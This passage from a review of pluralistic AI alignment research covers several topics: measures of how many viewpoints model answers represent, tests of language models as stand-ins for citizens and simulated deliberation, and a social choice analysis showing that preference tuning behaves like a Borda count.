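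Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate answers, so researchers can see where people disagree, although they still have to decide how to combine the conflicting choices.

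### How many viewpoints one answer covers

The Overton test applies to a single answer, which is all a user normally reads. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called OvertonBench, in which people who hold each view judge whether an answer represents it.

They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person received three of 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about values in everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well each of eight models' answers represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"), and voted on other participants' statements. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's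 average rating is at least 4. For a model *M* and a question *x* with a set of viewpoints *W*(*x*):

$$\text{coverage}(M, x) = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the answer covers}}{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x)}$$

With invented figures, the question about ageing parents might produce five groups:

| Viewpoint | Share of people | Average rating | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
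| Children have a duty to provide care | 40% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Only if the parents treated them well | 25% | 3.6 | No |
| The state should provide care | 20% | 4.1 | Yes |
| Parents should plan for themselves | 10% | 2.4 | No |
| It depends on what the family can afford | 5% | 3.9 | No |

The answer covers two of five viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.4. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which gives 0.6 here.

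A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.41 (DeepSeek V3), and most of the differences could be due to chance. On gun control, seven of the eight answers covered none of the six viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that, so the models' low scores can't be due only to leaving out small minorities. Rankings also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first on the political questions but next to last on the everyday ones.

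An answer can get a low OvertonScore even if it leaves no views out. A rating of 4 means "mostly represented", and an answer that gives five opposing views equal space may not mostly represent anyone. If every group rated such an answer 3, its coverage would be zero, so a perfect score of 1 may be impossible. Measures that only check what an answer mentions give much higher figures. For medical cases, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives models an average of 0.85 for mentioning the values that mattered to physicians, but only 0.62 for emphasising them.

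The score also depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups. About 60 people answered each question, and on the political questions the algorithm found 3 to 19 groups, some of them tiny. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage on diversity programmes was 0.25 because it covered one group out of four, and that group contained 1.7% of the participants, or about one person. On the whole, the groups do reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But 49% is high enough to suggest that some "distinct" viewpoints overlap a good deal.

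### Scores for newer models

The eight models in the human study date from 2025 or earlier, and repeating the study for every new release would be expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings from their written views and their ratings of other answers. On the political questions, the coverage scores based on these predictions were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The older o4-mini scored 0.36, so there is no sign that newer models cover more viewpoints.

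However, the predictions are a weak basis for comparing models. They were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, while using the average of a person's ratings of the other seven answers as the prediction was off by 0.70. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human results, but each ranking used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.23 from people's ratings and 0.33 from Gemini's predictions.

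### Training models to cover more views

Developers can also reward a model directly for the range of views it covers. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, start with a list of reference views for each of thousands of social situations. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each containing a list of perspectives and a summary. A second program pairs the perspectives with the reference views one to one by meaning, so an answer gets credit for each view only once. An answer can get up to 1.5 points for covering reference views, up to 0.3 for perspectives that differ from one another and up to 0.2 for its format. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt.

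Without the 0.3 points for distinct perspectives, answers from a model with 3 billion parameters kept getting longer during training, because extra text brought more chances to match a reference view. Including the points stabilized the length and left coverage about the same.

Fu and colleagues tested the results on a modified OvertonBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.337 when instructed to give several perspectives. After training, it scored 0.428 without such an instruction, close to the 0.441 that the much larger GPT-5.4 scored with one. These scores are not comparable with the human ones, but they suggest that a recent frontier model still misses more than half of the viewpoints when told to be pluralistic. Larger models do not always cover more in other domains either. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found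 that a model with 1 billion parameters generally covered more aspects of books in its reviews than GPT-4.1 did.

The method is partly circular because a language model generated the reference views and people only reviewed them afterwards. Training therefore rewards the range of views that an earlier model could already produce, and Fu and colleagues warn that this range may favour the values of majority groups.

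### Coverage, neutrality and approval

Developers promise political neutrality more often than they promise to cover many views. An answer can be neutral without covering much. For example, "People disagree about abortion, and you should decide for yourself" favours no party but gives neither side's reasons. An answer can also include many views and still seem partisan because the arguments it gives for some are stronger than those for others.

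Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage with their perceived neutrality, using an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall in which people judged whether answers to the same political questions favoured Democrats or Republicans. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. The model with the broadest coverage, o4-mini, ranked second most slanted in the earlier study. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off, but seven models are too few to establish one. Seven pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, more than a third of the time.

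A larger experiment suggests that an answer can present both sides and seem fair to both. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

They took real questions about 20 divisive issues from the discussion site Reddit and collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. In total, 7,434 Americans rated the answers. These are some of the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

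| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were nearly as even-handed as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. Each side rated the balanced answers only about 0.06 points lower than answers that argued its own case. As with negatively correlated sampling, a simple instruction produced much better results than the model's default behaviour. But two paragraphs can't adequately cover the six viewpoints on gun control in OvertonBench, so this result does not show that people would approve of answers that covered every viewpoint.

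On abortion, the balanced answer did 26% worse among people on the conservative side than an answer that argued their case. Stray and colleagues think drops this large occurred because people disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues also criticise the OvertonScore because it rises with every view an answer adds, even though extra views can put off other readers and make the text harder to follow. This criticism applies to the formula more than to the ratings behind it, since someone whose view gets one line out of ten may no longer feel represented. It applies fully to an automatic judge that only looks for matching views. For such judges, Wu and Bodhwani propose a second measure, validity, which is the share of an answer's views that people support. An answer that includes four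 of the five views people hold, plus six that nobody holds, has a coverage of 0.8 but a validity of 0.4.

Even with both numbers, someone must still choose whose views belong on the list. OvertonBench takes its list from Americans, and a panel in India or Brazil would produce a different one. Yang and colleagues say that broader coverage is not automatically desirable and leave the decision to researchers and the communities concerned. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing Overton measures also don't identify which topics a model leaves out. Two answers about ageing parents could both score 0.4, even if one omitted the case for state care and the other omitted the case for family duty. A government planning its care budget would get very different advice from each.

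## Tests of models as stand-ins for citizens

A government planning its care budget could try to fill the gaps in a model's default answer by prompting the model to answer as someone whose views are missing, such as a 67-year-old woman from Busan who left school at 15. This is called persona prompting. The Pew Research Center used a similar method in 2026 to build "digital twins" of its survey panel, giving a language model each member's profile and earlier answers, according to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026). If such stand-ins were accurate, a council could preview residents' reactions to a plan, or rehearse a citizens' assembly before paying for one.

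### Estimating opinions and acting them out

Suppose an official wants to know what women over 60 think about lowering the voting age. She can ask a model what percentage of them support it, or she can have the model answer 100 times, each time as a different woman over 60, and count the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first method "estimation" and the second "emulation".

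A model can be better at estimating how a group would answer a poll than at emulating its members, as GPT-4o-mini was in the poll comparison by Gong and colleagues. If 60% of women over 60 oppose a proposed change and each of 100 personas representing them gives the more likely answer, all 100 oppose it. To avoid this, the personas have to differ from one another as real women over 60 do, and a one-line description leaves out those differences.

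Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two tasks on 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. They used three open models, each in an untuned version and one trained further as an assistant. In the emulation task, the models answered in their own words and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers of the American public and six groups, such as Protestants and Republicans, with lower distances meaning a closer match.

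| Model | Estimation, untuned | Estimation, assistant | Emulation, untuned | Emulation, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.492 | 0.422 | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.460 | 0.347 | 0.443 | 0.643 |

Two of the three assistants imitated Americans less accurately than a guess that all four options are equally popular, which scores 0.582. By one measure of shared word pairs, the assistants' replies were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another than the untuned models' replies were. The assistants also exaggerated differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the untuned models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

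Claude Opus 4.6, which did only the estimation task, scored 0.267, better than any model in the table. Companies do not release untuned versions of their frontier models, so outsiders cannot check whether those versions would be better at standing in for citizens.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested emulation in South Korea. They used 640 personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, and each persona came with a short life story. Six models played all 640 and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The researchers took the questions from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Sol:

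| Position | Personas who chose it | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax benefits for families rather than cash payments | 11% | 56% |
| Easier home loans rather than more reserved housing | 98% | 53% |
| Flexible work for parents rather than higher leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Protecting the environment rather than economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Environmental penalties rather than voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |

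The average gap between personas and people ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-6 Sol's gap was 31 points with full personas and 41 with no persona, so the descriptions helped. The life stories didn't add to this improvement, since the gap was 30 points with only age, sex, education and region. The original surveys had offered people more than two options, which could have made the comparison unfair. But when Jang and colleagues gave the personas the original questionnaire, the gap was still 31 points on the seven questions they could compare.

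The personas also failed to show which groups supported a position more. In the survey, for example, people aged 60 and over supported environmental penalties slightly more than people in their twenties (53% against 49%). Among GPT-6 Sol's personas, the older group supported them less (32% against 39%). Across 110 comparisons of this kind, GPT-6 Sol got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. The other five models were each right between 29 and 51 times.

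By contrast, Imam (2026) reported much better results in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Imam gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national answers to a survey question and had them predict the answers of one group, such as an age band. The test covered 382 cases in which the group's real figure differed from the national one by more than sampling error. The predictions scored 79.3% to 82.9% for moving in the right direction, depending on the model and the prompt, while chance would give 50%. Predictions that left the national figure unchanged, which made up 14–20% of cases, counted as half right. When the models did change the figure, they moved it in the right direction 87–88% of the time.

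Imam founded the company that sells a competing system, which scored 84.3% in the same test. That commercial interest is no reason to inflate the Claude models' scores. However, outsiders can't reproduce the whole comparison because Imam does not disclose which surveys went into the company's model.

### Explaining the difference

The studies disagree partly because they count different comparisons. Only 39 of Jang and colleagues' 110 comparisons involved a human difference of more than 5 points. With about 750 people in each group, sampling error alone can produce a 5-point difference, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, with no true direction for a model to predict. Imam left such cases out. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because GPT-6 Sol did no better on the 39 larger differences, getting the direction right on 14 and wrong on 19.

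Imam's task was also easier, since the models only had to adjust the national result. A simple statistical rule that applied each group's usual deviation from the national average scored 76.8%, only 2.5 to 6.1 points below the Claude models. Another of Imam's tests suggests that a starting figure can greatly change a prediction. The company's own model predicted what share of passengers would change their behaviour if part of a metro line closed. It predicted 11.8% when given a conventional estimate of 9.3%, but 45% without a starting figure. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody knows which prediction is closest.

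Jang and colleagues' results for Americans suggest that the main reason isn't that models know less about Koreans than about Europeans. When GPT-6 Sol played 256 Americans, the average gap from Pew's results was 33 points. On three of the five questions, at least 97% of these personas took the same side, compared with 61–68% of real Americans.

Models can also get the direction of group differences right for Koreans. In a separate test about nuclear power, agents (models acting as participants) had profiles that included the party a person supported. Where two real groups differed by more than 5 points, the six models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Nuclear power is a familiar partisan issue in South Korea, whereas few people could guess how age affects views on tax benefits for parents. The models' estimates for each group were still off by 10 to 32 points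 on average.

The contrast between estimation and emulation fits these results well. Jang and colleagues had assistants emulate people, which assistants did badly in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, while Imam had them estimate. But neither Jang and colleagues nor Imam tried both tasks on the same questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the difference in task and how much from easier questions or a helpful starting figure.

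Once a poll has established national opinion, the official can use a frontier model to suggest which groups are probably more opposed than average, but the results do not support replacing the poll with 640 personas.

### Citizens who are too consistent

A simulated public also has to contain people with realistic combinations of opinions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold a consistent ideological package. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) write in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that personas instead hold opinions that fit a consistent ideological package.

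Bang and colleagues created personas by giving three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. The personas' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. Earlier tests had found that small models have problems with combinations of opinions. The frontier model in this study, GPT-6.1 Sol, also had the highest figure on both measures, although it was tested on only one survey.

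This error matters for anyone who uses a simulation to look for a compromise. Real Republicans who favour stricter climate rules, or Democrats who want lower taxes, may support a package that their party opposes. If the simulated public includes too few such people, agreement will look harder to reach than it is.

Researchers often try to make their personas less rigid by raising the temperature, adding a backstory or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods reduce the excess correlation mainly by making each persona's answers more random. People usually give similar answers when a pollster returns ten days later. With Qwen3.8 27B, the personas' consistency between interviews fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level, so a simulated follow-up survey would falsely show large changes of opinion.

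Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting individual traits: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and some issues on which it departs from its party's line. Personas with little interest in politics departed more often, as in Converse's account. When the researchers set all the methods to the same, nearly human level of consistency, this method had the smallest error in all six combinations of model and survey. Its error was still larger than the difference between two samples of real people, and it needs real poll results, broken down by party, to correct the answers.

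Giving models more information about each person does not remove the problem either. Wang and colleagues gave models eight of a real person's survey answers and had them predict other answers from the same person, with or without a demographic record of 15 facts. The records did little to improve predictions of individual answers.

They then swapped the records at random, so that a Republican's real answers might come with a Democrat's record. If the predictions depended mainly on a person's own answers, sorting them by the false labels should produce hardly any group differences. But the differences depended more on the label in the prompt than on the person. A model can therefore reproduce a known gap between groups with little information about their members, which also limits what we can conclude from Imam's result.

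Even with the correct records, the models made groups look too similar. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models exaggerated group differences instead, perhaps because their prompts contained a group label and no real answers. A minority that relies on a model to represent it can't know in advance whether the model will exaggerate its views or replace them with the majority's.

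### Discussions between simulated citizens

Simulating an assembly requires more than accurate opinions, because deliberation depends on people hearing and answering one another. Jang and colleagues put their personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the full transcript and then spoke once. They also recorded each agent's position privately before the discussion and after each round.

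The transcripts looked like good deliberation. Two other models scored GPT-6 Sol's discussions on parts of the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure that gives points for justifying a position, appealing to the common good and showing respect. The agents were respectful and responded to one another more in each round. On average, each agent offered 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion. Depending on the question, 35–50% of agents changed sides.

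Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent also spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. These are average numbers of agents, out of six, who supported a position at the end:

| Position | After a discussion | After a sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Tax benefits rather than cash payments | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Protecting the environment rather than economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
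| Easier home loans rather than more reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| Environmental penalties rather than voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |

All these groups began with three agents on each side, yet most ended close to unanimity, whether or not the agents could see one another. In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent. The other participants still had a small effect on individual groups, mostly on the question of environmental penalties. That was the only question that had divided GPT-6 Sol's personas fairly evenly at the start.

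If an agent changes its mind without hearing an argument, its position was probably never stable. On six of the seven questions, groups that started unanimously on one side ended up close to groups that started unanimously on the other. The end point was on the side that most personas had chosen in the initial survey.

Adding a line to the first round's prompt to remind agents of their starting position greatly reduced this drift. At most 1% of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides with the line, compared with about half without it. In the other models, the proportion fell from 40–50% to between 1% and 27%. An organiser could therefore turn a simulated consensus into a deadlock by adding one sentence to the instructions.

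Discourse scores would not capture the difference. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on justification and respect, and the monologues matched the discussions on all three parts of the index. A polite, well-argued transcript is therefore not evidence that any participant was open to persuasion. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, so models that reason at length before each turn might behave differently.

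### A simulated panel and a real one

In 2017, a citizens' panel in South Korea considered whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers' surveys included one before the panel received any information, one after presentations and study materials, and one after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' records in the initial survey, which listed their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then discussed it in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side:

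| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction. All six models correctly stated the real recommendation when asked directly. Giving the plant a fictional name, so that the agents couldn't use this information, did not bring the results meaningfully closer to the real panel's. Sealed monologues again produced results close to those of the discussions, differing by at most 9 points.

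The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because their agents had only a few hundred characters of text and three short turns, while the panel had three days with experts and moderators. The steady 59% also doesn't reflect the panel's main change, a fall in the share of undecided members from 35.8% to 3.3%. The table leaves these people out, so it can't show whether the agents make up their minds as people do. On a separate question with an undecided option, the share of undecided agents ranged from 11% to 67% across models at the start, and from 0% to 27% at the end.

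Another experiment tested whose arguments the agents follow. Every agent received an argument against its own position, and only the stated source varied. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own last statement, 93% of GPT-6 Sol's agents adopted it. The share was 75% when the prompt gave no source, 34% when the source was an expert, and 18% when it was another participant. In all six models, attributing the argument to another participant made it less persuasive than giving no source. People seem to respond differently. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Westwood that found persuasion between peers to be the most effective kind in deliberating groups.

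### Measuring whether a group reasons together

If good manners and changed minds are both unreliable signs of deliberation, researchers need to measure something else. Niemeyer and colleagues propose the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which is meant to measure meta-consensus. Before and after deliberating, members of a group rate their agreement with 20 to 40 statements (called considerations) about an issue and rank a few policy options.

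For each pair of members, *i* and *j*, the researchers calculate two correlations: how similarly the two rated the considerations, ρ(*C*), and how similarly they ranked the options, ρ(*P*). In a group that shares an understanding of the issue, these correlations should be close. People with similar reasons should want similar policies, and people with opposed reasons should want opposed ones. In the version that *The Deliberative Deficit* uses, with *n* pairs in the group, the index is:

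$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

Here is an invented example with three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are discussing the voting age:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.6. Chloe disagrees with the other two about both reasons and policies, but this barely lowers the score because her policies differ from theirs about as much as her reasons do. If she had given in to the group and ranked the options exactly as Ana did, without changing her view of the considerations, their correlation on options would be 1, the difference between them would rise from 0.3 to 1.2, and the DRI would fall.

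Niemeyer and colleagues found that the DRI rose in 16 of 19 real forums, which were made up mostly of randomly selected citizens. On the jury that discussed the Bloomfield Track, it rose from −0.07, about what random answers would produce, to 0.49. The jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start, but campaigners on both sides had drawn attention to misleading claims. In a Swedish study, the index rose in two groups that deliberated, but not in a control group that only completed the surveys.

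A high score does not mean that a group's reasons are true or that everyone had a fair hearing. *The Deliberative Deficit* acknowledges that the index does not account for power or for forms of communication other than argument.

### How groups of models score

Maurice Flechtner applied this index to language models in *The Deliberative Deficit*. The study covers 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. It used 11 set-ups, nine with a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1, and two with a mixture. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the survey twice. In another third they received a basic instruction to deliberate, and in the rest the instruction also told them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. The results for this detailed instruction, except for discourse quality, which averages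 both kinds of discussion, look like this:

| Measure | Groups of models | Groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity of answers before deliberation | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers. The human discourse scores come from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, and the other human figures from 407 people in assemblies on the same 12 topics.

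The models' discussions were about as good as people's, but their gain on the DRI was less than a third as large. Pooled over all 12 topics, this gain is statistically significant (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple tests). However, an interval that allows for the choice of topics runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero, and the results for individual topics are not significant after correction. Estimates for individual topics range from a gain of about 0.24 on a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, to losses on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner sees a pattern of models doing better on practical questions than on ethical ones, but 12 topics are too few to confirm it.

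The human gain is uncertain too. Its interval, 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps with the models' interval, so the exact ratio between the two gains means little. The DRI may also be unsuited to groups that are nearly unanimous from the start. If all five agents gave identical answers, every correlation would be 1 and the DRI would be 1, leaving no room for improvement.

Low diversity is the clearest finding, but the design contributed to it. In most groups, five copies of one model received the same instructions at a temperature of zero, so there was little to make them differ. Even mixing models from different companies raised the starting diversity to only about 9.5, half the human level. This suggests the models share much of their outlook, as the studies of written answers also found. According to Flechtner, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different parts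 of the same position.

Flechtner tried to fix this in a small pilot with personas based on real people. He sorted assembly members into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations, had a model describe each cluster's views, and gave each of five agents one description. Across 60 runs on three topics with two models, starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI did not improve, with an estimated change of −0.058 that is not distinguishable from zero.

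The agents also changed differently from people. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement on policy options rose by 0.104 and agreement on considerations by 0.077. Among the agents, agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, while agreement on options hardly changed.

Two details of the set-up make this result hard to interpret. The instructions told each agent to "adopt this viewpoint consistently", which gave it little reason to change its mind, and Jang and colleagues found that much weaker reminders can stop an agent from changing its position. The clusters also differed greatly in size. On energy policy they contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each had one agent, so a single person's unusual opinions carried as much weight as those of 14 others. The pilot shows that diverse descriptions aren't enough to reproduce human deliberation. It is weaker evidence of what models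 would do if their instructions left them free to be persuaded.

A 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which Flechtner summarises, compared 54 individual models with 526 participants in 24 deliberations. Each model completed the same survey as the participants, and the researchers calculated how consistent its answers were with theirs. People averaged 0.34 and models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But the participants answered after deliberating, while the models had seen no testimony or transcript. Despite this disadvantage, more than half of the models scored about as well as people when averaged across cases. Newer models and those that reason at length were not systematically better.

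### What simulations leave untested

All these experiments put models in the place of citizens, so they don't test whether a model can help real people deliberate, which is what most advocates of the technology propose. A model that is a poor stand-in for citizens may still be a good mediator, since real participants can reject a draft that misrepresents their views. Flechtner accepts several supporting uses, such as translating and summarizing information, but he doubts that high rankings of an AI mediator's drafts prove that the participants reasoned well together.

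Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to collect arguments for people to examine, since their agents gave many reasons on both sides. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* explores a similar role, in which a model represents arguments and values rather than persons. It is unclear how well the simulated arguments would match the ones real groups care about, because the surveys Jang and colleagues used record people's opinions but not their reasons.

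Researchers have started to put models into conversations with real people, whose opinions may change as a result. *Consensus or Diversity?* describes Dutch group discussions of climate policy in which AI personas built from large opinion polls raised arguments that no one in the group had made. Other groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the conversation and looked for common ground. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with six models, and the researchers judged the models' influence on people's views using deliberative polls as the standard.

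## What voting theory shows about combining preferences into one model

A simulated assembly represents each citizen separately, whereas preference tuning uses thousands of people's choices between answers to shape a single model that then answers everyone. This is a collective decision, so social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, applies to it. The theory can be used to identify the voting rule that ordinary preference tuning follows, which no developer set out to adopt, and the drawbacks of using another.

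### How fitted scores become a Borda count

The formula given earlier for fitting reward scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It describes one person who makes random mistakes, choosing almost at random between answers of similar value but nearly always picking the better one when the difference in value is large.

Labels from many people don't fit this description. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer answer *a* and 40 firmly prefer answer *b*, the model treats them as one hesitant person who picks *a* 60% of the time. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer information on other topics to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income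 students. Training on everyone's pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users a little but hurts the students who need the grant a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that scores fitted to people's pooled choices rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins.

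Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the scores *r* fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If the prediction for *a* were too low, raising *r*(*a*) would improve the fit. The left side is the answer's Borda score, expressed in shares of voters, and the right side increases with *r*(*a*), so an answer with more wins gets a higher *r*(*a*). Ernst Zermelo used this equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

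The result assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. If annotators see some answers more often than others, wins against those answers count for more. A real reward model also scores every answer with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind, unlike the pure Borda count, can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the other.

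### How a paraphrase can change the winner

An example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, shows how the Borda count can overrule a majority. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue. Three others rank them blue, red, green. These are the wins in each pairing:

| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
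| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these 15 comparisons puts red 0.31 points above blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The scores also have to account for red's 5–0 win over green, and one number per colour can't reproduce all three pairwise results.

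Blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a method for training models should always select a Condorcet winner when there is one. The Borda count's choice of red is still reasonable, because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics object that this favours bland answers.

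The effect of green is harder to defend. Between red and blue alone, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green makes red the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. All five people rank green directly below red, so green could be a clumsier paraphrase of red. Language models produce many such near-duplicates, so the number of versions of each answer in the training data can affect which answer wins. The studies of written answers found that training can't learn a preference for an answer nobody wrote, and this example shows that a superfluous answer can also distort the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires deciding how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

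Routine data processing can also change the voting rule. Before training, many developers replace the individual labels for a pair of answers with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, under which the option that wins the most head-to-head votes comes first. For the five people above, that step alone changes the winner from red to blue.

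### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

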